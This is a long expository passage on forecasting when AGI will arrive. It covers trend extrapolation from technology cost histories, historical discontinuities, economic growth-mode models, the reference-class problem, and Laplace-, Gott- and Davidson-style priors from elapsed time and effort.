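All three had the same model and the same anchors, and they discuss the subject constantly. Their early dates nearly coincide, but the dates at which they reach 90% are as much as 40 years apart. Better anchors do little to narrow that gap, which comes partly from how likely each thinks it is that the model omits something. Halstead, for example, thought the model's 70% by January 2030 was overconfident and lowered it to 60%.

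METR found in November that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, which provided an early test of the uplift-anchored model. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this implies a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, which used Kokotajlo's inputs, had given less than a 4% probability to an acceleration that large by then. Using uplift may have improved the threshold, but it did not make the model's forecast for the next three months reliable.

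They responded by adding more axes. Their new milestone was a *Superhuman AI Researcher*, reached when a company would rather rely on AIs alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Extrapolating AIs' skill at choosing experiments gave July or September 2027. Extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation gave late 2027, and extrapolating self-reported uplift gave mid-2028. For a milestone these forecasters believe is so close, the choice of axis moves the date by about a year. But all of these extrapolations assume that the trends of 2026 will continue for at least several more months.

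## How long trends last: evidence from other technologies and economic history

Other technologies have left long records of how trends continue and end. A researcher can pick a past year, extend each trend using only the data available then, and measure how far the forecast was off. If the errors follow a regular pattern, the researcher can use them to estimate the probability that a new trend will stay close to its extrapolated path. This is the best argument that trends can supply probabilities, because they come from past forecast errors rather than a hunch.

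### Fifty-three technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, ran this test on the yearly costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polystyrene, Japanese beer and American milk. The cost of a transistor fell by about 39% a year and that of milk by about 2%. They assumed that every cost nevertheless follows the same kind of process, a *random walk with drift*:

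y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the natural logarithm of the cost, μ is its average yearly change (the drift), and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. Each technology has its own μ and K. In a random walk, a shock that raises the cost in one year leaves every later cost higher than it would have been. If costs instead scattered around a fixed line, the shock would affect only that year's cost.

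Suppose a forecaster estimates μ from the last m yearly changes and extends it τ years ahead. The forecast can miss because new shocks accumulate, which contributes K²τ to the variance of the error. It can also miss because the estimate of μ is off, and that mistake grows with every year of the forecast, contributing K²τ²/m. Together:

variance of the error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

When the forecast reaches as far forward as the data reach back, the two contributions are equal.

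Farmer and Lafond set m at 5 and made every forecast that their data allowed up to 20 years ahead, 6,391 in all. Dividing each error by the technology's own K let them pool beer with transistors. The squared errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but they were about twice as large. The likely reason is that shocks persist, so that an unusually good year tends to precede another. Farmer and Lafond therefore let a fraction θ of each shock carry over into the following year, which changes the formula to

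variance = K² / (1 + θ²) × [(1 + θ² + 2θ(m − 1)/m) × (τ + τ²/m) − 2θ]

The series were too short to estimate θ separately for each technology, so a single value was used for all. A value of 0.63 matched the errors well at nearly all horizons.

Their worked example is the price of solar modules, which stood at $0.82 per watt in 2013. From 33 years of data they estimated μ at −0.10 and K at 0.15. For 2030, 17 years ahead, the central forecast is

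0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 17) ≈ $0.15 per watt

The simple formula gives a variance of 0.58, and the version with persistent shocks gives 1.07, or a standard deviation of 1.03. For the price not to fall, the forecast would have to miss by 1.7, or 1.65 standard deviations. This has a probability of about 5%, compared with little more than 1% if shocks did not persist. Even with a third of a century of data, the 95% range runs from two cents to $1.13, a more than fiftyfold difference.

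### A prior learned from data

A forecaster with only a few years of cost data on a new technology can use the pattern of forecast errors from the other 53 technologies. This pattern is a prior in the ordinary sense, since the forecaster has it before seeing how the new trend turns out, but it comes from thousands of tests. AI forecasting has no such record. Sarma and colleagues note that the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to check its calibration.

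Hume's problem remains, because the forecaster still assumes that future errors will resemble past ones. But that is a weaker assumption than that one particular trend will continue. Farmer and Lafond did not model abrupt changes of trend, but several of their series contain them, so the pooled errors already include errors from some trends that failed.

"How Predictable Is Technological Progress?" assumes that all technologies follow the same kind of process, which it calls a bold assumption. The study began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including crude oil and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. It judged improvement over each complete series, so a technology that improved at first and then stalled for long enough could drop out before the test began, which would make trends look more durable than they are. Even among the remaining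 53, progress more than about a decade ahead tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

Checking a time trend against a different method of extrapolation doesn't help much, because both can be wrong together. *Wright's law*, for example, relates cost to cumulative production instead of time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that forecasts from Wright's law were only slightly better than those from time trends, and that the two usually missed in the same direction.

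A forecaster who applies the pooled errors to AI also has to assume that AI belongs in the same class as these technologies. The fastest-improving of them is DNA sequencing, whose cost fell by a factor of about 2.3 a year, while effective compute grows perhaps tenfold a year. Part of that growth comes from companies spending more on training, and forecasters can't tell from unit costs how long budgets can keep rising.

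The difference in speed matters because technologies that improve faster also improve more erratically. Farmer and Lafond fitted a straight line and a power law to this relationship. For tenfold yearly growth, the straight line gives a K of 1.77 and the power law gives 0.92. The table uses both to show the probability that effective compute is above the toy case's middle threshold, five orders of magnitude away, at each date. It assumes six years of past data.

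| Yearly noise, K | End of 2029 | End of 2031 | End of 2034 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.92 | 3% | 50% | 91% |
| 1.77 | 16% | 50% | 76% |

The lower rows are proper probability distributions over dates, and their spread comes from the record of other technologies, so in that sense trends can generate probabilities. But both values of K come from the same 53 technologies, none of which is fast enough to show which value is right for AI, and the forecaster also had to choose the threshold.

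### Sudden jumps

If shocks are normally distributed, an enormous leap in a single year is almost impossible, but history contains a few. The energy that explosives released per kilogram had risen so slowly that the first nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend. That figure comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), which measures jumps in years of progress at the previous rate. If a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, a new record of 800 represents 100 years of progress in five years, a discontinuity of 95 years.

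For *Discontinuous progress in history*, researchers at AI Impacts looked for inventions that might have caused a leap, and then for measures on which to test them. They examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to superconductors. Twenty trends had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress, and 15 had one of at least a hundred years. Some of these jumps might reflect poor data, so the researchers also judged whether the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to stand out. By this stricter standard, 12 of the 38 trends (32%) had a jump of at least a hundred years. The researchers expect more careful work to change the list of events behind these jumps by no more than three.

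Trends averaged 0.001 such jumps a year, which implies about a 1% chance of one in a decade. AI Impacts treats its figures as a loose upper bound, because it picked trends likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* covers a different set of 50 technologies and finds big discontinuities in 12. Its author guesses that a third of those would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which would be 8% of the technologies instead of 32%.

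This low rate is less informative about AI than it seems, because the study measures jumps in years of progress at the previous pace. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a hundred-year jump would multiply it by 10¹⁰⁰. A sudden thousandfold increase would count as only three years, too few to appear in the study, but would immediately take the toy case past its nearest threshold.

The count of jumps also omits lasting changes in speed. After the invention of printing, the doubling time of European book production fell from 104 years to 43. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a discovery in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Such changes can bring the date of a milestone forward by more than a single jump does.

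The study's two AI trends were smooth. The ratings of the best chess programs had no jump of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018. The error rate in image recognition also had no such jump in 2012, when AlexNet, the program that drew many researchers to deep learning, won a major contest. However, there were only two earlier years of results to compare AlexNet with.

Even so, AGI might be an exception to the usual rate. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* discusses one argument for this. Humans are vastly more successful than other hominids, although little evolutionary time separates them, so a small change in brains may have produced a very large change in abilities. Someone who finds this convincing has a reason from evolution, rather than from any technology trend, to set the base rate aside.

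### Breaks in AI's own trends

AI trends have changed speed at least twice. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* identifies a change around 2010 in how fast the size of training runs grew, and another around 2024 in how fast time horizons grew.

The speedup in AI progress since 2024 matters to a forecast, even though it is too small for AI Impacts to count as a discontinuity. METR's time horizon has doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with every 196 days since 2019. Two years at the faster rate bring as much progress as 4.4 years at the slower one. That would put progress 2.4 years ahead of schedule, far below the ten years AI Impacts requires to count as a discontinuity. But a forecaster who kept using the slower rate would expect every future horizon to take 2.2 times as long to reach.

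The earlier change in the trend was probably larger. Moore's law amounts to growth of about 40% a year, which multiplies compute by 29 in a decade. Compute for recent training runs has grown fivefold a year, which would multiply it by almost ten million over the same period. A forecast that training compute would grow only as fast as chips improved would therefore be too low by a factor of more than 100,000 after ten years at the recent rate.

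Two bends in 16 years suggest a rate of one every eight years, which gives a 46% chance of another within five years. This estimate is very rough because the bends are in different quantities and people picked them out after seeing the charts. Both bends also made AI progress faster, so neither is an example of a slowdown.

### Money, power and chips

Limits on money, electricity and chips could cause a slowdown, but recent evidence doesn't show this happening. Training compute was still growing fivefold a year in November 2026, and METR saw no bottleneck in Anthropic's progress that month. Sarma and colleagues think compute trends have real predictive value, because they follow from the economics of hardware and from investors' informed bets. New data centres and chip factories also take years to build, so part of the next few years' growth is visible in advance.

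That reasoning works only for the near future. If the largest training run cost $1 billion today and spending on it tripled every year, it would cost $1 trillion after a little over six years and $100 trillion, roughly the world's annual output, after ten and a half. Growth in spending must therefore slow at some point, but we can't tell when from past figures. Electricity supply imposes a similar limit, since a run a thousand times larger needs a thousand times the energy unless chips become more efficient.

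A limit on spending would delay a forecast more than overturn it. Suppose that in the toy case spending stops growing at the end of 2028, just as effective compute crosses the nearest threshold. If each year algorithms still become three times more efficient and a dollar still buys 40% more computation, effective compute grows 4.2-fold a year instead of tenfold. It then crosses the middle threshold in late 2033 instead of at the end of 2031, and the farthest in 2038 instead of 2034.

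The delays would be longer if algorithmic progress slowed too, which is plausible because researchers need compute for their experiments. They would be shorter if AIs took over enough of the research to speed it up. Neither effect has a long enough history for a forecaster to estimate its size by extrapolating a trend.

### A sequence of growth modes

Economic history contains a much longer trend, which some researchers have used to predict a transformation without including AI in their equations. World output probably took thousands of years to double in early prehistory but doubled between 2000 and 2019, and if growth has sped up before, it might do so again.

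Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, describes the past two million years as a few periods of steady growth, each much faster than the one before. The simplest version adds exponential curves together:

world output = A₁ × 2^(t/d₁) + A₂ × 2^(t/d₂) + …

Each term is a growth mode with its own doubling time d. A faster mode eventually overtakes slower ones, even if it starts very small. Four terms fit the data with an average error of 1.8%, compared with 10% for a single curve that reaches infinity on a finite date.

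Hanson prefers a version that combines two modes x and y as (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a). A large value of a makes the change from one mode to the next abrupt, and a value near zero makes it gradual. This version needs only three modes.

| Mode | Doubling time | Largest from |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 CE |

The world economy grew about 250 times faster under farming than under hunting, and about 140 times faster under industry than under farming. If the next mode of growth brings a similar increase, the economy will double every one to two weeks.

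Hanson dated the change by assuming that industry would multiply output about as much as an earlier mode had before the next mode replaced it. With the four-term sum, this gives 1963, 2032 or 2066, depending on the earlier mode chosen. In the preferred version, the two economic precedents give 1976 and 1996. Both dates had passed by the 2000 revision, so Hanson also tried another measure of each mode's growth, which gives 2067 and 2075.

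These dates are based on two or three transitions, too few to show how much the gaps between them vary. The preferred version also did worse than the four-term sum in Hanson's own test. Using only data up to 1900, the preferred version forecast that output would grow 22-fold in the twentieth century and the four-term sum forecast 35-fold, while actual growth was 37-fold.

Later growth has not supported the preferred version either. That version had a doubling time of 6.3 years, when the actual doubling time was about 15 years. Hanson's explanation was that the world was midway through a slow transition to the industrial mode, but the next doubling took 19 years. In the abstract of a later version of the paper, Hanson claims only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

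### Growth that rises with size

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, replaces separate modes with one rule, that a larger economy tends to grow faster. The model describes how world output Y changes over a very short time dt:

dY = (s × Y^(1+B) + δ × Y) dt + σ × √(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW

The first term in brackets represents reinvestment and the second depreciation, with δ usually negative. The last term adds random shocks, such as plagues and lucky inventions, whose size depends on σ. The exponent B determines how strongly the growth rate depends on the size of the economy. If B were zero, growth would be exponential on average.

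Roodman's preferred estimate of B, from data since 10,000 BCE, is 0.55. Each doubling of output then raises the growth rate by 46%, apart from shocks and depreciation, so the next doubling takes 68% as long. As in the *AI 2027* curve, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. If the most recent doubling took 19 years, all later doublings together take about 41 years, and output becomes infinite in about 2060.

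The full model's median date is 2047, with a standard error of eight years. It is earlier because the fitted equation implies faster growth today than the world has had. The date also depends on which historical data the forecaster uses.

| Data | Median date of infinite output or population |
|---|---|
| World output since 10,000 BCE | 2047 |
| World output since 1 million BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 2041 |
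| World output since 1 million BCE, yearly figures after 1950 | 2060 |
| World population since 10,000 BCE | 2175 |

Infinite output is impossible, and Roodman doesn't predict it. He takes the result to show that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest. Output might rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or it might collapse. When Roodman changed a related model so that production depleted natural resources, output crashed instead of exploding.

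In a plain-language companion, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), Roodman also tested the model's predictions by fitting it only to the data before each date and checking where the next figure fell in the forecast distribution. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th. All four figures since 1990 were low. Three very high results in a row suggest that the industrial revolution broke with the earlier pattern, and the recent low ones suggest that growth has since left the accelerating path.

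The forecast date has also moved later. With data up to 2000, the model's median was 2031. Another 19 years of data moved it 16 years later, to 2047. An older forecast of this kind did worse. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population, and the curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. They probably meant the date as a joke, but the curve fitted their data very well. The population growth rate peaked in 1968 and has since halved.

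### Why growth stopped accelerating

*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* asks whether growth over the coming centuries will stay steady, rise radically or fall back towards zero. Researchers have built models for all three.

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) points out that output per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, although world output accelerated over the last 10,000. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* explains how both can be true. New ideas become harder to find, so steady growth requires a growing number of people to look for them. For most of history, higher output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. This loop could make growth accelerate, but it ended when richer families began to have fewer children, so growth would not necessarily have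 accelerated after 1880.

AI could restore the feedback loop between output and ideas if higher output paid for more AIs and those AIs produced more ideas. Economic history therefore supports only the conditional claim that growth would probably accelerate once machines could replace human researchers. It gives no independent date for transformative AI, so a forecaster still has to estimate when machines will be able to replace those researchers.

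Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, dispute even steady exponential growth. They find strong evidence, across countries and periods, that productivity rises by a roughly constant amount each year rather than a constant percentage. If productivity stands at 100 and gains one point a year, it grows by 1% now but by only 0.5% once it reaches 200. The growth rate would therefore keep falling for as long as that pattern lasted, but their evidence cannot show whether AI will end it.

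### The reference-class problem

Each of these estimates places AI, or the present century, in a set of past cases. Any event belongs to many such sets, and an outcome may be common in one and rare in another. A 60-year-old smoker who runs marathons is both a smoker and a marathon runner, and an insurer would charge those two groups very different premiums. Philosophers call this the *reference-class problem*. Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that it affects every account of probability that could guide our decisions, including those that treat probabilities as degrees of belief.

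The next table shows the effect on one question, whether an AI trend will break within ten years.

| Cases used | Rate of breaks | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' trends, all years pooled | 0.02% a year | 0.2% |
| AI Impacts' trends, average of the trends' own rates | 0.1% a year | 1% |
| AI Impacts' trends, counted by new data points | 1.4% a point | 13% if there are ten points |
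| AI's own bends since 2010 | one in eight years | 71% |

The first three rows are based on the same study and differ only in the counting method. Pooling all the years gives a lot of weight to the few trends that cover thousands of years with poor data. Counting by data points makes a break look more likely in a field with new results every month.

The last row uses cases much closer to the one being forecast, but there are only two, and they are changes of speed rather than sudden jumps. Narrowing the class usually makes its cases more like AI but leaves fewer of them, and the forecaster can't determine from the cases alone where to stop. Anyone who estimates the chance of AGI per year of effort from the record of other research goals must also choose how narrow a class to use.

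Mixing the classes still requires a choice of weights, and those weights are a prior, just like the weights on thresholds. Equal weights on the second and last rows give 36%, while weights of 90% and 10% give 8%.

Some reference classes are still better than others. A forecaster has good reasons not to apply hundred-year jumps to a quantity that grows tenfold a year. It also helps to divide a forecast into parts and find a class for each. The price of computation fits well among Farmer and Lafond's technologies, which already include transistors and memory chips. Algorithmic efficiency fits less well, and spending on training hardly fits at all.

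Farmer and Lafond's figures for transistors imply that a ten-year cost forecast has a standard deviation of about half an order of magnitude. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it increases by that much in six months. Their pooled record of 53 technologies is therefore most reliable about hardware prices, which account for little of the disagreement over dates. It offers much less guidance on spending and algorithms, and none on the threshold.

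## Priors from elapsed time and effort

A forecaster who doesn't know where the threshold for AGI lies still knows roughly how long people have been trying to reach it. Researchers usually date the field of AI to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, which makes 2026 the 71st calendar year without AGI. The forecaster can use simple mathematics to turn that count into a probability for each future date, without measuring what AI systems can do.

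### Laplace's rule of succession

Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. Using the fraction of past days with a sunrise as the probability would give 100%, even after only three days, which are too few to justify certainty about the fourth. The same method would give AGI a probability of zero, because it hasn't been developed yet.

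Laplace's solution treats each day, or in this case each year, as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, q. Before the first trial, every value of q between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If q is the true chance, n failures in a row have a probability of (1 − q)ⁿ, so each failure shifts belief towards smaller values of q. The probability that the next trial succeeds is the average of q, weighted by these likelihoods. With both integrals running from 0 to 1,

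P(success on the next trial) = ∫ q(1 − q)ⁿ dq / ∫ (1 − q)ⁿ dq = 1 / (n + 2)

If that trial also fails, n rises by one and the calculation starts again. The probability that the next m trials all fail is therefore

(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + m)/(n + m + 1) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

because each denominator cancels the numerator after it. The probability of at least one success is what remains, m/(n + m + 1).

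By the end of 2020 there had been 65 failures, and 16 years remained until the end of 2036. Laplace's rule then gives AGI a probability of 16/82, or about 20%, by 2036. At the end of 2026, with 71 failures and ten years to go, it gives 10/82, or 12%.

### Gott's argument from elapsed duration

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published a similar rule in 1993. If you come across something at a random moment in its existence, the fraction of its lifetime that has already passed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If it has lasted for a time T, the probability that it ends within a further time t is therefore t/(T + t).

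Gott had thought of this in 1969 at the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. The formula gave the Wall a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it fell 20 years later. Applied to 71 years without AGI, the formula gives a 12% chance that AGI will arrive within the next ten years, almost exactly Laplace's answer.

The argument works only if the moment of observation is random, and for AI it may not be. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that far more people wonder about AI timelines now than in 1960. If their number grows exponentially until AGI arrives, half of them will be asking during the last doubling period before it, so a typical one should expect AGI sooner than the formula implies. This correction requires forecasters to treat themselves as random members of the group, which is at least as debatable as Gott's original assumption.

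Davidson's simpler reason for caution is that elapsed time is a good guide to remaining time only when it is long compared with what we would have expected anyway. For example, we should expect a month-old building to last much longer than another month, because most buildings do.

### Davidson's four inputs

Laplace's rule is also too optimistic about AI. It implies that the researchers at Dartmouth should have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance of arriving within ten. If a trial lasts a month instead of a year, the ten-year figure rises to 99%, although nothing about the research has changed. Davidson's 2021 report on semi-informative priors attributes the problem to the 50% chance of success that the rule assigns to the first trial. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, and this initial optimism still makes the rule's estimates too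 high after 65 years without success.

His framework replaces Laplace's fixed assumptions with four inputs that the forecaster chooses. The *first-trial probability*, p, is the chance of success on the first trial. The number of *virtual successes*, v, determines how firmly the forecaster holds to p as failures accumulate. It gets its name because the initial belief works like a record of imaginary earlier trials, of which v succeeded. After n real failures, the probability that the next trial succeeds is

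1 / (1/p + n/v)

The other two inputs are the date from which to count failures and the definition of a trial. With one virtual success, the same cancelling as before gives

P(arrival within m trials) = m / (1/p + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule is the special case in which p is 1/2. The next table counts calendar years from 1956. The second column shows the number of years within which a forecaster in 1956 would have given AGI an even chance of arriving.

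| First-trial probability | Even chance after | AGI by 2036, from end of 2020 | AGI by 2036, from end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 year | 20% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 49 years | 12% | 7.7% |
| 1/100 | 99 years | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 299 years | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 999 years | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| 1/3000 | 2,999 years | 0.5% | 0.3% |

The probabilities for 2036 fell between 2020 and 2026 mainly because fewer years remain. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the probability for the next 16 years was 4.2% in 2020 and is 4.1% in 2026. The drop is small because six more failures are weak evidence to someone who expected the work to take centuries.

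### Choosing the first-trial probability

The probability differs far more between the rows of the table than it did after six years of failure. Davidson concludes that the first-trial probability affects the forecast more than any other input and is by far the hardest to estimate. He uses four reference classes to estimate it.

| Reference class | First-trial probability it suggests | Davidson's view of it |
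|---|---|---|
| Ambitious goals of serious scientific fields | Above 1/3000; 1/300 or, optimistically, 1/50 | Most informative |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| High-impact technologies that fields were pursuing in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 | Weakly informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

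For the first class he lists 11 achievements in science and technology, which took a median of 75 years. The list leaves out projects that failed, so he lowers his estimate to a 25% chance within 100 years of effort, which corresponds to 1/300. The third row is a check for absurd results. If scientists are pursuing ten transformative technologies and each has a high chance of success every year, the method predicts more revolutions per decade than anyone should expect.

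Mathematical conjectures have the best data, because researchers at AI Impacts recorded how long mathematicians took to resolve them, but Davidson doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI. One academic reviewer of his report thought the data were more relevant than he did, as evidence of how often breakthroughs happen. This is another instance of the reference-class problem, since the closest comparisons to AGI have the poorest records.

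Davidson chooses a range for p from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best estimate. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. In a forum discussion, he conceded that knowing AGI had not arrived might have influenced his range. If it did, he counted the failures twice, once in choosing p and again in updating it, and his probabilities are too low.

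The number of virtual successes matters less. Suppose the chance per year starts at 1/100 and 50 years pass without success. With a tenth of a virtual success, the chance falls to 1/600; with ten, it falls only to 1/105. Davidson finds the drop to 1/600 much too large and the drop to 1/105 much too small. He prefers values between a half and one. At a first-trial probability of 1/300, going from a half to one raises the forecast for 2036 only from 3.6% to 4.2%.

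The start date can matter more. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, counting from 1956 gives 8.9% by 2036. Counting from 2000, about when, on one estimate, a billion dollars could first buy computers as powerful as a brain, gives 12%. Counting from 5000 BC, because people have arguably been trying to automate their work since then, gives 0.2% if a year in the Bronze Age counts as much as a year of modern research. Davidson instead weights each year by its technological progress. The whole period before 1956 then counts as only 139 modern years, and the forecast rises to 5%.

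He also considers that AGI might be impossible. If that possibility starts with a weight of 20%, a first-trial probability of 1/50 gives a 7.9% chance of AGI by 2036, but the more optimistic 1/10 gives only 5.9%. This is because the long failure is stronger evidence of impossibility for someone who expected success within about a decade, and it raises their probability that AGI is impossible to 67%.

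### Trials that pass faster as the trend rises

A prior based only on calendar years doesn't account for how much work people do in them. *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, a summary published by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), describes Davidson's method in two stages. He first assumes that AI is a research effort of typical size, then uses trends in its inputs to adjust for how fast they are growing.

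One of his alternative trials is a 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years that people have ever spent on AI. He derives it from a standard economic model in which A is the level of AI technology, L the number of researchers, and δ a positive constant:

dA/dt = δ × L × A^φ

The exponent φ determines how much past progress makes new progress easier or harder, and evidence from other fields suggests that it is below 1. If R is total researcher-years so far, the equation implies that A is proportional to R^(1/(1 − φ)). A 1% rise in R therefore always raises A by the same percentage, which is about 2% if φ is 0.5. Davidson then assumes that every 1% rise in A has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. He defends this judgement by arguing that nobody knows even the order of magnitude of the work required.

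His other alternative is a 1% increase in the compute of the largest training run so far. The table gives his probabilities of AGI by 2036, as of the end of 2020. The high estimates also assume faster growth in researchers and compute.

| A trial is | Low p | Central p | High p | High p, late start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| A 1% rise in researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
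| A 1% rise in compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Part of the rise in the compute row comes from a late start date, which gets half the weight in the row's central and high estimates. To combine the rows, Davidson gives each definition a starting weight, chosen by intuition, and then reduces the weight of those that gave AGI the highest probability of arriving by 2020. He also assigns a 10% probability to AGI being impossible. The resulting probability of AGI is 8% by 2036 (range 1% to 18%) and 20% by 2100 (range 5% to 35%).

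It is possible to rerun his basic compute rule, which counts from 1956, with newer figures. He adjusts the first-trial probability so that AI would match the calendar-year forecast if its researcher-years grew at 4.3% a year, the average for American research. A first-trial probability of 1/300 then means an even chance of AGI after researcher-years have doubled about 18 times. Davidson also guesses that one such doubling is worth five doublings of compute, which makes about 90 doublings of compute, or 27 orders of magnitude. Since 1% steps are so small, the "−1" in the formula stops mattering, and

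P(arrival) = x / (27 + c + x)

Here c is the number of orders of magnitude by which compute has grown since 1956, and x is the number still to come before the deadline. Davidson starts from the compute a dollar could buy in 1956, so c was nearly 18 by 2020. Since then compute has grown about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's dashboard, which brings c to about 22 at the end of 2026. Those six years added more than four orders of magnitude, compared with the little over three that Davidson had cautiously assumed for the whole period to 2036.

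The next table shows the probability of AGI by 2036 as seen from the end of 2026. Growth of 40% a year is roughly what better chips alone would provide.

| First-trial probability (per calendar year) | Calendar-year trials | Compute trials, 40% growth a year | Compute trials, fivefold growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 0.9% | 1.3% | 6% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 2.9% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 4.5% | 18% |

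At fivefold growth, 162 trials pass each year, compared with 34 at 40% growth. The trend therefore greatly affects the forecast, raising it from 3% to 12% in the middle row. Ten more years of fivefold growth would need an enormous rise in spending, so the last column is closer to an upper limit for this rule than a central estimate.

But measurements of compute only help to choose a column. A forecaster who knew the exact size of every training run from 1956 to 2036 would still have to choose the chance per trial, and in the last column that choice moves the answer from 6% to 18%. The forecaster must also judge how many doublings of compute are equivalent to one doubling of researcher-years. Davidson used five, based on progress on a single image-recognition benchmark. If the figure is only one, the 12% becomes 20%.

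### Whether there was ever a first trial

A commenter on the forum LessWrong called the whole model worthless because it gives the first year of research the same underlying chance of success as the seventieth. The commenter argued that the earliest attempts at any specific invention have essentially no chance, and that success becomes possible only once other people have supplied the prerequisites, then soon becomes nearly inevitable. For example, inventors in ancient Greece could not have made an electric light bulb in hundreds of years of trying. The commenter therefore saw no sense in picking out a "first trial" and asking how likely it was to work.

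Another participant replied that Thomas Edison did find a filament by something like repeated trials, testing thousands of materials with little idea which would work. The critic answered that people had already been making incandescent lamps for decades, so Edison's trials were only the last short part of the effort. The critic has the stronger historical argument. Nobody could have built AGI in 1957, so a model that makes 1957 the most likely single year for it is flawed.

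Davidson replies to this kind of objection in Appendix 12 of his report. His results, he argues, don't depend on the trials being real. With one virtual success, the framework gives the following probability, before any research begins, that AGI arrives on exactly the nth trial:

P(n) = β / ((β + n − 1)(β + n)), where β = 1/p − 1

A forecaster can use this formula directly to spread belief over the total effort that AGI requires, without assuming that each year has its own chance of success. There may be a sharp threshold, as there was for the light bulb, and the formula then represents the forecaster's uncertainty about whether it lies 30 or 3,000 years into the effort.

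That answers the complaint about a constant chance, but P(n) is still highest for the first trial. Davidson therefore supposes that AGI requires several separate achievements, each with its own unknown difficulty. The chance is then very low in the early years, rises for some decades and slowly falls. If the probability of AGI within the first 100 years stays at 25%, the original model gives 4.2% by 2036, two required achievements give 5.4%, and 100 give 6.9%. The probability by 2036 rises because the 100-year total is fixed, so lower probabilities for the 1950s and 1960s mean higher ones for later decades.

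These versions agree so well because they contain no information about how many of the achievements are already complete. A forecaster who knew that three independent achievements were still missing in 2020, each after 64 years of failure, would estimate a less than 1% chance of completing them all by 2036, even from Laplace's generous starting point. The prior is therefore robust to the number of achievements required only if the forecaster ignores which ones are complete.

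Davidson expects other reasonable distributions to change his estimate by less than a factor of two, though he admits the argument is not conclusive. He makes an exception for forecasters who are confident of an end-point, such as the 10⁴¹ FLOP that Cotra estimated for evolution. For them he spreads 80% of the probability evenly over the orders of magnitude between 10²¹ and 10⁴¹ FLOP. With heavy spending, this gives a 29% chance of AGI by 2036, compared with 13% from his basic compute rule. Under this prior, each tenfold increase that fails to produce AGI makes the next one more likely to succeed, because fewer are left. The effect of past failure on the forecast therefore depends on whether the forecaster is confident of an end-point.

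Three academic reviews accompanied the report. *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020), by Robin Hanson, opens by complaining that in less than ideal mathematical papers, the key assumptions are scattered and readers have to dig for them. Another reviewer called the report the most serious attempt at the question they had seen, but would not bet money on its conclusions. This reviewer worried about how the chance of success would change after each breakthrough or if a government turned against AI research, and about considerations nobody had thought of. Davidson agreed that he had probably left out some considerations, and described his result as one perspective on the date of AGI.

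### Karnofsky's burden of proof

Many people feel that a forecast of transformative AI this century is so wild that it needs exceptionally good arguments. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky shared that first reaction and tried to work out what could justify that reaction. A founder who says her startup will be the next Google needs strong evidence to overcome a low prior, which comes from all the other startups whose founders believed the same. Karnofsky asks how low the corresponding prior is for AI.

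Counting centuries gives a very low prior. If humanity has existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries and will last about as long again, the chance that this century is the most important is between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000. Karnofsky put the chance at 15–30%. He argued that our century is unusual in ways that have nothing to do with AI, but still ended up with a prior about a hundred times lower than his estimate.

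Davidson's prior put the probability of AGI at 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. For the same years, Karnofsky's probabilities for AI that could automate the work of advancing science and technology were more than 10%, about 50% and about two thirds. He called the prior's figures "not much lower" and concluded that forecasters who use details of AI progress do not face an enormous burden of proof.

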